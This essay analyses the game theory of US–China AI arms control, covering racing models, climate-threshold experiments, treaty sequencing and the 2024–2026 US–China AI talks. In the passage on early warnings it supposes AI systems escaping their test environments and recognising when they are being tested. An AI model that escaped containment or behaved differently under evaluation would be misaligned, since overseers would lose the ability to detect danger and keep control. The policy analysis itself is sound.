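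They also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. With the same numbers and a shared cost of 2, a single round is a prisoner's dilemma. Ignoring any profits along the way, if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, a country that always keeps to the baseline expects 5. A country that accelerates expects only 3.3, because its rival will probably have time to follow. If the chance is 80 percent a round, cheating is worth 5.4 and the deal fails. A cap would therefore be easiest to hold while governments thought AGI was distant. The example probably makes the deal look more stable than it would be, since the model keeps the chance of arrival constant when a country accelerates, even though countries accelerate to reach AGI sooner.

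The most varied results come from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). Two of the paper's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In the paper's model, a state can pause, which carries no risk, or race, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins. The paper examines how bad catastrophe must be, as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely, before pausing serves a state's own interest.

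For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest where luck plays a small part, the paper's formulas give a prisoner's dilemma when catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they give an assurance game, which the paper calls "Trust". Above 8.9 times, each state pauses regardless of what the other does.

The results change if one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states raced or both paused. When catastrophe is between 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as winning is good, the leader pauses because it expects to win anyway, and the laggard races because racing is its only real chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". If an American government slowed down as a precaution, it might tempt a weaker rival to speed up, and reassuring the rival would not help.

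The model's "pause" is much milder than a ban on building, because a pausing state can still win. When evenly matched states both pause, one of them goes on to win safely, and a state that pauses while the other races still has an 18 percent chance of winning. If a pausing state had no chance of winning, the top band, in which a state does best to pause even if its rival races, would disappear. The rival would impose the 15 percent risk of catastrophe in any case, so racing too would always be the better response. The states would then be in a prisoner's dilemma if catastrophe was less than 2.3 times as bad as winning is good, and in an assurance game otherwise. The model supports slow, careful development better than it supports the moratorium that the paper recommends.

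| Model | What holding back means | Danger when one state races, compared with two | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Katzke and Futerman | Not building | Extreme in both cases | Assurance game |
| Abraham and colleagues | Building more slowly and safely | The same | Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game |
| Roussel and colleagues | Pausing, with some chance of winning | About 12 percent against 15 percent for equal states | Any of four, depending on the lead and the cost of catastrophe |

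*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a second RAND paper (Root, 2026), begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or the option of striking first makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds the risk that misuse, loss of control or the spread of the technology will harm both countries.

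Much of the disagreement therefore concerns the models' assumptions. A writer who assumes that a state wants superintelligence for its own sake and that the risk is small will find a prisoner's dilemma, while one who assumes that a state would build it only out of fear will find an assurance game. In the four-game example, if winning were worth 5 instead of 10, any risk at all would make mutual restraint better than building alone.

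### How dangerous governments think it is

Governments act on their own estimates of the risk, and nobody has measured the actual risk. Their decisions also depend on how bad they think a catastrophe would be. In the four-game example, catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good, so a government benefits from building alone only if p, the risk of catastrophe, is below about 4.5 percent. If the government thought catastrophe was only twice as bad as winning is good, the limit would rise to 17 percent. At 100 times as bad, it would fall to half of one percent.

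Many AI researchers put the risk above 4.5 percent. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 percent figure on surveys. One of these covered more than 2,700 researchers, and between 38 and 51 percent of them saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Rendall and colleagues report from the same survey that 40 percent saw at least a 50 percent chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. These figures are opinions about something that has never happened, and around half of the researchers put the chance of extinction-level outcomes below 10 percent.

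Governments' beliefs are less clear. Roussel and colleagues argue that official concern is rising, and point to the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries recognised catastrophic risks from frontier AI, and to the safety institutes that followed. Since then, the institutes' network has dropped "safety" from its name, and Trump has said he wants to leave the technology alone. Rendall and colleagues quote his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. They add that this complacency may at least make preventive war less likely.

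China's position is also uncertain. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they note that most of the talk of a race comes from Americans. But in 2025 Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a plan to pursue superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. A company's plan is weak evidence of what its government wants, but American advocates of racing can cite it.

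One government that thinks the risk is low can be enough to start a race. Suppose state A believes the risk is 3 percent if one state builds superintelligence and 6 percent if both do, while state B believes the figures are 10 and 12 percent. A builds regardless of what B does. B would have kept to a ban, but since A is building, B expects a payoff of −7.6 if it joins and −10 if it stays out, so it builds too. A treaty would need to restrain A and reassure B. Giving B more evidence of the danger would not help unless it also convinced A.

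The more possible builders there are, the more likely it is that at least one will judge the project safe enough. If each of five builders independently has a 20 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 67 percent (1 − 0.8⁵). Rendall and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse", because the least cautious party determines the outcome for everyone. Roussel and colleagues likewise expect that adding more states to their model would leave less room for a pause.

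Governments share an interest in making any superintelligence project safer. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has reason to share methods for keeping AI under control. In the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

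Sharing safety research could, however, start a race between states that had been holding back. Suppose better methods cut p from 10 to 3 percent and q from 12 to 6 percent. If the two states were already racing, each one's expected payoff would rise from −7.6 to −1.3. But if fear had kept both from racing, the same methods would turn their assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, and each one's expected payoff could fall from 5 to −1.3. Safety research is still worth sharing when restraint is unlikely to last. If a ban is holding, governments may need to strengthen its monitoring as the technology becomes safer, because building it will be more tempting.

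### Experiments with a danger point

These models assume the odds of catastrophe are fixed. The danger may instead begin at a threshold, as when a fish stock falls too low to recover. Economists have studied this problem for climate change, where warming beyond some level might cause sudden and irreversible damage.

In theory, a known danger point can replace an enforcement agency. If countries can avoid catastrophe only if each does its full share, any country that does less brings the catastrophe on itself. Scott Barrett (2013) writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that "nature herself enforces an agreement". No country can prevent the catastrophe alone, so they still have to agree to do their shares, but a treaty is well suited to that. If nobody knows where the danger point is, a country that does slightly less raises the risk only slightly, and it may be tempted to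 save the money.

Knowing where a danger point lies does not guarantee that a group will avoid it. Barrett discusses an experiment in which Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave each member of a six-person group €40 to contribute or keep over ten rounds. If the group contributed less than €120, each member had a 90 percent chance of losing whatever they had left. Members would each have kept €20 if everyone had contributed €20, but only €4 on average if no one had contributed. Five of the ten groups fell short of €120. Barrett thought the main reason was almost certainly that the players could not communicate, whereas countries negotiating a treaty can.

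In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) found experimentally that groups cooperated well when they knew what would trigger a catastrophe but not how bad it would be. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know the threshold that would trigger it.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) then measured how much uncertainty about a danger point a group could tolerate. In their experiment, 500 students at the University of Magdeburg played in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, whoever had bought it. If the group bought too few chips to avoid the danger point, each member lost €15. Players made a non-binding announcement of how many chips they intended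 to buy, and then made their real choice once. Ten groups played each of five versions of the game, which differed in how uncertain the danger point was but kept its average at 150 chips.

| Chips needed to avoid the loss | Groups that avoided it for certain | Players who bought at least what they had pledged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| Between 145 and 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
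| Between 140 and 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| Between 135 and 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| Between 100 and 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The value of the last few chips explains the sudden drop. When the range runs from 145 to 155, each chip within it makes the group ten percentage points safer. That is worth €1.50 to the buyer, who pays a net €0.95 for an expensive chip. When the range runs from 140 to 160, each chip adds only five points, worth €0.75, so a selfish player stops buying. In theory, the dividing line is a range of 15.8 chips, and the results changed between 10 and 20. The players had a coordination problem when the range was narrower than 15.8 chips and a prisoner's dilemma when it was wider. In the 145–155 version, the six groups that did not buy enough chips to be certain of escaping the loss still had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping it.

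The students played only once, and the range never changed. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested whether a group could recover if better information arrived later. In the experiment, 240 people played ten rounds in groups of six, again with ten groups for each version. Some groups knew from the start that they needed $120. The others knew only that the figure was between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some of these groups learned that it was between $84 and $156, some learned that it was between $108 and $132, and the rest learned nothing more.

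Only the narrower warning, which put the figure within 10 percent of its true average, increased cooperation and made catastrophe less likely, and it did not do so reliably. Hurlstone and colleagues had suspected that early uncertainty might lower cooperation too far for it to recover in the remaining rounds. In the earlier studies they reviewed, groups facing an uncertain danger point still cooperated more than groups facing none.

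### Does this apply to AI?

The danger point for AI would be the level of ability beyond which people could no longer control a system. Nobody knows what that level is, or whether better safety methods would move it, so governments are in a worse position than the students who knew the danger point was between 100 and 200. In a related climate experiment, uncertainty did the most damage when players did not know the odds of each possible value, and governments don't know those odds for AI.

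The mechanism behind the experiments does apply to AI. Suppose an index measures the ability of AI systems, and control is equally likely to fail at any point between 100 and 200. Each of two states gains 1.5 for every point it adds to the index, and both lose 100 if control fails. At 100, adding a point carries a 1 percent risk, an expected loss of 1, so a state goes ahead. Each safe step shortens the remaining range, which makes the next step riskier. The state stops only at about 133, after running a one-in-three risk of catastrophe.

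A state that also counted its rival's losses would see an average loss of 2 from the first step and stay at 100. Both states could therefore gain by agreeing to stay there, but each would be tempted to go a little further, which is a collaboration problem. If they knew that control would fail between 100 and 110, the first step would carry a 10 percent risk of losing control, and a state taking it would lose 10 on average. Each state would then stop at 100 without an agreement.

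Governments cannot solve this problem by agreeing on a limit. If a treaty limited AI systems to 100 on the index, a state that passed 100 would still lose only 1 and gain 1.5. An agreed limit deters a state only if others punish a breach or if the real danger begins close to the limit. Barrett and Dannenberg likewise concluded that when uncertainty is large, countries need an enforcement mechanism, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol.

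In other respects the experiments are a poor guide to AI. The students added their purchases together, so a generous player could make up for a mean one, but no state's restraint can make up for another state building an uncontrollable system. The students also gained less than a euro per chip by defecting, while a government might expect to gain a great deal of power by building superintelligence. These differences suggest that restraint would be harder to achieve than in the laboratory.

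Cooperation may be easier with fewer parties. The ten students were strangers who chose only once, so they had little basis for trust. The United States and China are far ahead of everyone else, and they can watch each other for years and could respond to a breach. We also can't infer much about how a president would behave from students with different experience and stakes, and officials have advisers to work out the odds for them.

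The finding about the size of the catastrophe may be the most useful for negotiators, because it means officials need not agree on whether loss of control would kill everyone or only wreck the world's computer networks, provided they all expect it to be very bad. They do need some agreement on which systems are dangerous. Most of the warnings that Roussel and colleagues cite are about how bad the outcome could be, such as statements that superintelligence could end humanity. Evidence that a particular kind of system has begun to evade its makers' controls would help show which systems are dangerous.

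Incidents could supply such evidence, as early warnings did for Hurlstone's groups. If several systems of similar ability escaped their test environments, governments would have better reason to think the danger point was near. But an escape may have another cause, such as a badly secured computer, and a period without escapes may mean only that the systems recognised the tests. The warning that helped in the laboratory was also far more precise than any that AI researchers can give, and the players had no reason to distrust the experimenters who gave it. A warning about AI would probably come from a company or government with an interest in how its rivals responded.

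## Whether to start with the easy agreements

Governments would have more reason to believe a warning about a dangerous AI system if they already used the same tests and had seen one another report incidents honestly. This is an argument for settling coordination problems before collaboration problems, such as limits on training. Critics reply that easy agreements use up time and political attention, and that the hard ones may become impossible in the meantime.

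### The case for easy agreements first

Officials who negotiate a small agreement find out who makes decisions on the other side and whether those people answer messages. They can also settle terms that a stricter agreement will depend on, such as how to measure what it limits. Until both sides know how to do that, neither can accuse the other of breaking the limit.

Nuclear testing shows how much a shared measurement can matter. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test any weapon underground with a force above 150,000 tonnes of TNT. Each estimated the size of the other's explosions from the shock waves they sent through the ground, but the same explosion produces stronger waves in some kinds of rock than in others. American officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, but many seismologists thought the officials had misread the data. In 1988, each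 government let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site, and in 1990 the US Senate approved the treaty. Relations had also improved by then, so the measurements were not the only reason the treaty succeeded, but they gave both sides a common way to tell whether a test was too large.

The political scientists Robert Keohane and David Victor made a broader case for this order in 2016, writing about climate change. They argued that the agreements with the most to offer states often would not enforce themselves. Governments that start with the hardest problems tend to end in deadlock, as they did at the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, which tried to settle too many issues among too many countries. Keohane and Victor recommended starting with smaller problems and smaller groups, then using the confidence gained to attempt deeper agreements. Their example was trade, where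 governments first cut the highest tariffs, which was clearly in their own interest, and only decades later created the WTO, with binding rules and a way to judge disputes.

Part of their explanation is that lower tariffs strengthen exporters, who then press their governments for more open trade. Small agreements can also show what governments really want. By the time the Paris climate conference opened in late 2015, 184 countries had filed pledges, so researchers could compare what each was prepared to do.

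Keohane and Victor also warned that an easy agreement may capture only a small part of the possible gains, and that a badly designed institution is hard to change. Climate policy has not yet confirmed their view of the later steps. Global carbon dioxide emissions were higher in 2025 than in 2015, although they might have been higher still without the Paris pledges.

### What an easy success proves

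Suppose Washington thinks Beijing is equally likely to be reliable or opportunistic. A reliable state keeps every promise it makes, while an opportunistic one keeps a promise only when cheating would not benefit it. If Washington then sees Beijing comply with a rule, how much it learns about Beijing depends on how likely an opportunist would have been to comply too.

| Rule | Chance that an opportunist complies | Washington's confidence after seeing compliance |
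| --- | --- | --- |
| A common format for test results | 100% | 50% |
| A rule that is mildly tempting to break | 60% | 63% |
| A rule that is very tempting to break | 20% | 83% |

Washington learns nothing from seeing Beijing use the common format, because any government would use it. It could become more confident by watching Beijing keep a series of rules that are mildly tempting to break. If an opportunist made a fresh decision about each rule, Beijing would have to comply with five of them to raise Washington's confidence above 90 percent. If each took two years to negotiate and observe, that would take a decade. Even a decade may be too short, because an opportunist that expects a bigger prize later has reason to keep its small promises now.

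An agreement meant to build trust should include something a government might be tempted to avoid. Two governments would learn more about each other if each reported an embarrassing incident than if both adopted the same reporting form. The form is still useful because they will need it whether or not they trust each other.

Small agreements can also replace larger ones. A president who has announced a dialogue can tell voters that the government is dealing with the problem, and the pressure to do more may fade.

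AI may also advance too quickly for a slow sequence of agreements. In the ozone negotiations, 30 months passed between the first treaty and the first binding limits. If the length of tasks that AI models can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR recently measured, it would grow about 300-fold in that time. Some hard agreements, including a cap on training, would also become harder to keep as the technology advanced.

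### Starting with the hard part

A government that settles the easy issues first may give away its bargaining power. Suppose an agreement to share test methods would be worth 3 to each of two states, while a training limit would be worth 6 to state A and leave state B worse off by 2. If A offers both together, B gains 1 overall and has reason to accept. If they share test methods first, B already has its 3 and will refuse the limit.

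The threat works only if A would really go without the easy agreement, and A would lose 3 by doing so too. Withholding an emergency line to win a concession elsewhere would be reckless.

Starting with the hard agreements has had mixed results. In November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a naval conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American battleships, some of them unfinished, and naming British and Japanese ships that should go too. The governments signed a treaty within three months, and its limits lasted until the end of 1936, after Japan had given notice that it would leave. In June 1946, the United States proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority with inspectors and penalties. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to give up their bombs first, and the talks were deadlocked by the end of the year. In the naval case,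 nobody could hide a battleship for long, and all the main powers wanted to save money. A cap on AI training that needs inspectors inside laboratories looks more like the 1946 proposal.

In a Chatham House paper, Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that talks, however well designed, will produce binding limits now. They argue that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry by treaty, and that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to its model weights and training processes. They think a crisis could change this by forcing governments to decide quickly and weakening those who would normally block a deal. After the 2007–08 financial crisis, for example, governments set up the Financial Stability Board to monitor risks across the financial system, and regulators wrote Basel III, a stricter set of international banking rules.

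Wilkinson and colleagues do not want a crisis, and they acknowledge that crises have often led to rules, but not reliably to good ones. Their cases suggest that governments respond best when they can use existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. They therefore want governments to draft treaties in advance, agree on which AI risks are unacceptable, give safety institutes authority to act in an emergency, and build back channels.

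Much of this preparation is the same as the first steps in the easy-first strategy, but it serves a different purpose. A shared test or a draft treaty would be useful after a disaster even if negotiating it had built no trust. The plan's main weakness is that it needs a disaster bad enough to frighten governments but mild enough to leave them able to respond, and they would have to agree on what had caused it. If they mistook an AI accident for an attack, they might speed up their own programmes instead of cooperating.

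### From the hotline to SALT

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the closest the Cold War came to such a test. One message from Khrushchev during the crisis took almost 12 hours to reach the White House in readable form. On 20 June 1963, the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter line, the first "hotline". On 5 August, they signed the treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

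Both ideas predated the crisis. The two governments had suggested better links between their leaders earlier in 1962 and had been negotiating over tests for years. This fits the Chatham House argument well, since the governments already had drafts from earlier talks when the crisis made agreement urgent.

The hotline solved a coordination problem, and it was useful without leading to anything else. During the June 1967 war between Israel and its neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the scene to investigate, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake them for an attack on Egypt.

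There is less evidence that these first steps led to SALT. The two governments were about to announce talks on strategic weapons in August 1968 when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia. The talks began in November 1969 instead. By then two things had changed, neither because of the hotline. Satellites could count launchers, and the Soviet Union had nearly caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, so it no longer had to fear that a limit would keep it behind.

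The SALT negotiators also worked on the easy and hard issues at the same time. In September 1971, while they were still arguing over missiles, their governments signed two smaller agreements, one to improve the hotline and one on notifying each other of nuclear accidents. The missile agreement followed in May 1972. The smaller agreements probably helped by showing that the talks could produce something.

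The 1963 test ban is better evidence for the critics. President John F. Kennedy presented it as a first step. Once tests moved underground, radioactive fallout fell sharply and the public worried less. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. A treaty banning all tests opened for signature only in 1996 and has still not entered into force. The partial ban probably eased the pressure on governments to agree on a full one. But they had already tried to negotiate one and failed, so the alternative may have been more years of testing in the open air.

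### From Vienna to Montreal

The ozone agreements are the best precedent for starting small. In March 1985, 20 countries and the European Community signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and data exchange but set no limits on CFCs. They settled for this because the United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to ban most CFCs in spray cans, the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, and neither side would give way. The delegates asked the UN's environment agency to hold workshops on the disputed questions and to call a conference on binding limits, in 1987 if possible.

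Two months later, British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning severely each spring. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990, the protocol's members agreed to phase out CFCs.

Keohane and Victor treated Montreal as an agreement that began with steps worth taking anyway and became more demanding later. That is a fair description, but the 1985 convention did little to change what governments wanted. They changed their minds because of the news from Antarctica, the prospect of substitutes and, later, the trade restrictions on countries that stayed out. The convention mainly gave them a deadline for negotiating and workshops where experts could compare evidence. This allowed delegates to respond to the Antarctic news in 1987, before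 scientists had proved that CFCs caused the thinning there.

### First steps that were also last steps

In 1971, the United States, the Soviet Union and many other states signed a treaty that banned nuclear weapons from the seabed beyond coastal waters. None of them had put any there. The treaty also committed them to keep negotiating further measures against a seabed arms race, but it set no date, and no further treaty followed. The 1971 treaty restricted nothing that anyone badly wanted to do, and it did not cover missile submarines, which mattered far more.

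An example closer to AI comes from the United States and China. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for its own firms. They also set up a hotline and regular meetings of senior officials, who met three times by the end of 2016. The first Trump administration replaced the meetings with a new dialogue, which met in October 2017 and then lapsed. In late 2018, a senior official at the US National Security Agency said that China was breaking the promise. The hotline and the meetings were easy to set up, but they depended on leaders who wanted to use them and did not give either side a way to prove or punish cheating.

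### The United States and China, 2024 to 2026

The United States and China have so far followed something like the easy-first order on AI, though perhaps without much planning. At their first official talks on AI, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, American officials raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials objected to American technology restrictions. The two sides announced neither a joint statement nor a date for another meeting. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping declared that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. About two weeks later, the United States tightened its controls on selling advanced memory chips and chipmaking tools to China.

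The talks resumed under Trump as part of trade negotiations. On 20 September 2026, the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng met Bessent in New York. Xinhua's report, *China, US have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges* (2026), ends with a single sentence on AI. Chinese state radio called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism. Days later, during Xi's state visit, the two governments agreed to a standing dialogue and an incident channel. Xinhua listed AI seventh among the visit's eight outcomes. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) notes that the summit left technology competition unresolved.

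Some of this was deliberate sequencing. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November that they should lengthen the list of things they cooperate on and shorten the list of problems, according to Chinese state television. But the easy agreements need not be about AI. George Chen, a consultant quoted by Ng, thought the two leaders might start with farm trade to build trust, because AI and chip controls were much more contentious.

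Competition intensified in the days before that meeting. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again, extending them to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. On the same day, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about an AI declaration that the United States had reportedly signed with nine other countries. According to the Chinese business news site Yicai, the ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied that nobody should form closed, exclusive blocs on AI.

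The September agreement called for another round of the AI dialogue in November. In a speech before the summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 17 November, EconoTimes still described the talks as due. By early December, neither government had publicly reported a separate session. Perhaps officials met privately, or the leaders' hour-long meeting took its place, but no exchange of test methods has become public.

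### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

The two governments describe the outcome of the Shenzhen meeting differently. In the Chinese account, which does not mention military decisions, Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. According to the Russian state news agency Sputnik, Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi had agreed to set AI safety rules together. Bessent said they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how this would work.

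Bessent gave two versions in one interview, which AsiaOne carried. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that no "major" military operation should start without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the order to begin an attack.

The difference affects which game the two militaries are playing. Neither president is likely to want a machine to start a war, whatever the other does, so the narrow version mostly asks them to do what they would do anyway. The broad version demands much more. A two-minute human check matters little when planners choose targets a day ahead, but a ship may have less than a minute to stop a fast missile. If one side let its machines fire without human approval, the other would be at a disadvantage in such a fight. A military that fears this has reason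 to remove its own human checks, which makes the problem an assurance game. If removing the checks is worthwhile even when the other side keeps them, the problem is a prisoner's dilemma. Outsiders could rarely tell whether a person had approved a particular shot, so a broad rule would be very hard to verify.

| Step | What kind of problem it addresses | What it still lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | None yet, since the two sides only exchanged views | A second meeting |
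| Human control of nuclear weapons use, November 2024 | Almost no conflict, as each side probably wants this anyway | Little, unless one side comes to doubt the other |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Could settle coordination problems, such as test methods | A public result |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Close to a common aversion | Named staff and a threshold for alerts |
| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | Almost no conflict if narrow, an assurance game or prisoner's dilemma if broad | An agreed text and, if broad, verification |
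| Chip controls, 2024 and 2026 | A contest for advantage, in which Washington acts alone | Any agreement |

None of these steps requires either government to give up an advantage it clearly wants, so they are weak evidence of how either would behave under a training cap, which is not on the announced agenda. In September, Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

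The chip controls could help with a harder agreement, since Washington could offer to relax them in return for limits it could verify. But Bessent said in the same interview that Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips they are still allowed to buy, because China was trying to build its own. He thought China was probably many years behind. If it catches up, the offer will be worth less, which is a reason not to leave the hard bargaining until last.

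Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the chip curbs and an unfinished tariff deal to test the improvement in relations. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Going by the ozone and seabed treaties, a commitment to negotiate a specific rule by a set date, with named officials to prepare it, would be more useful than another declaration about human control.
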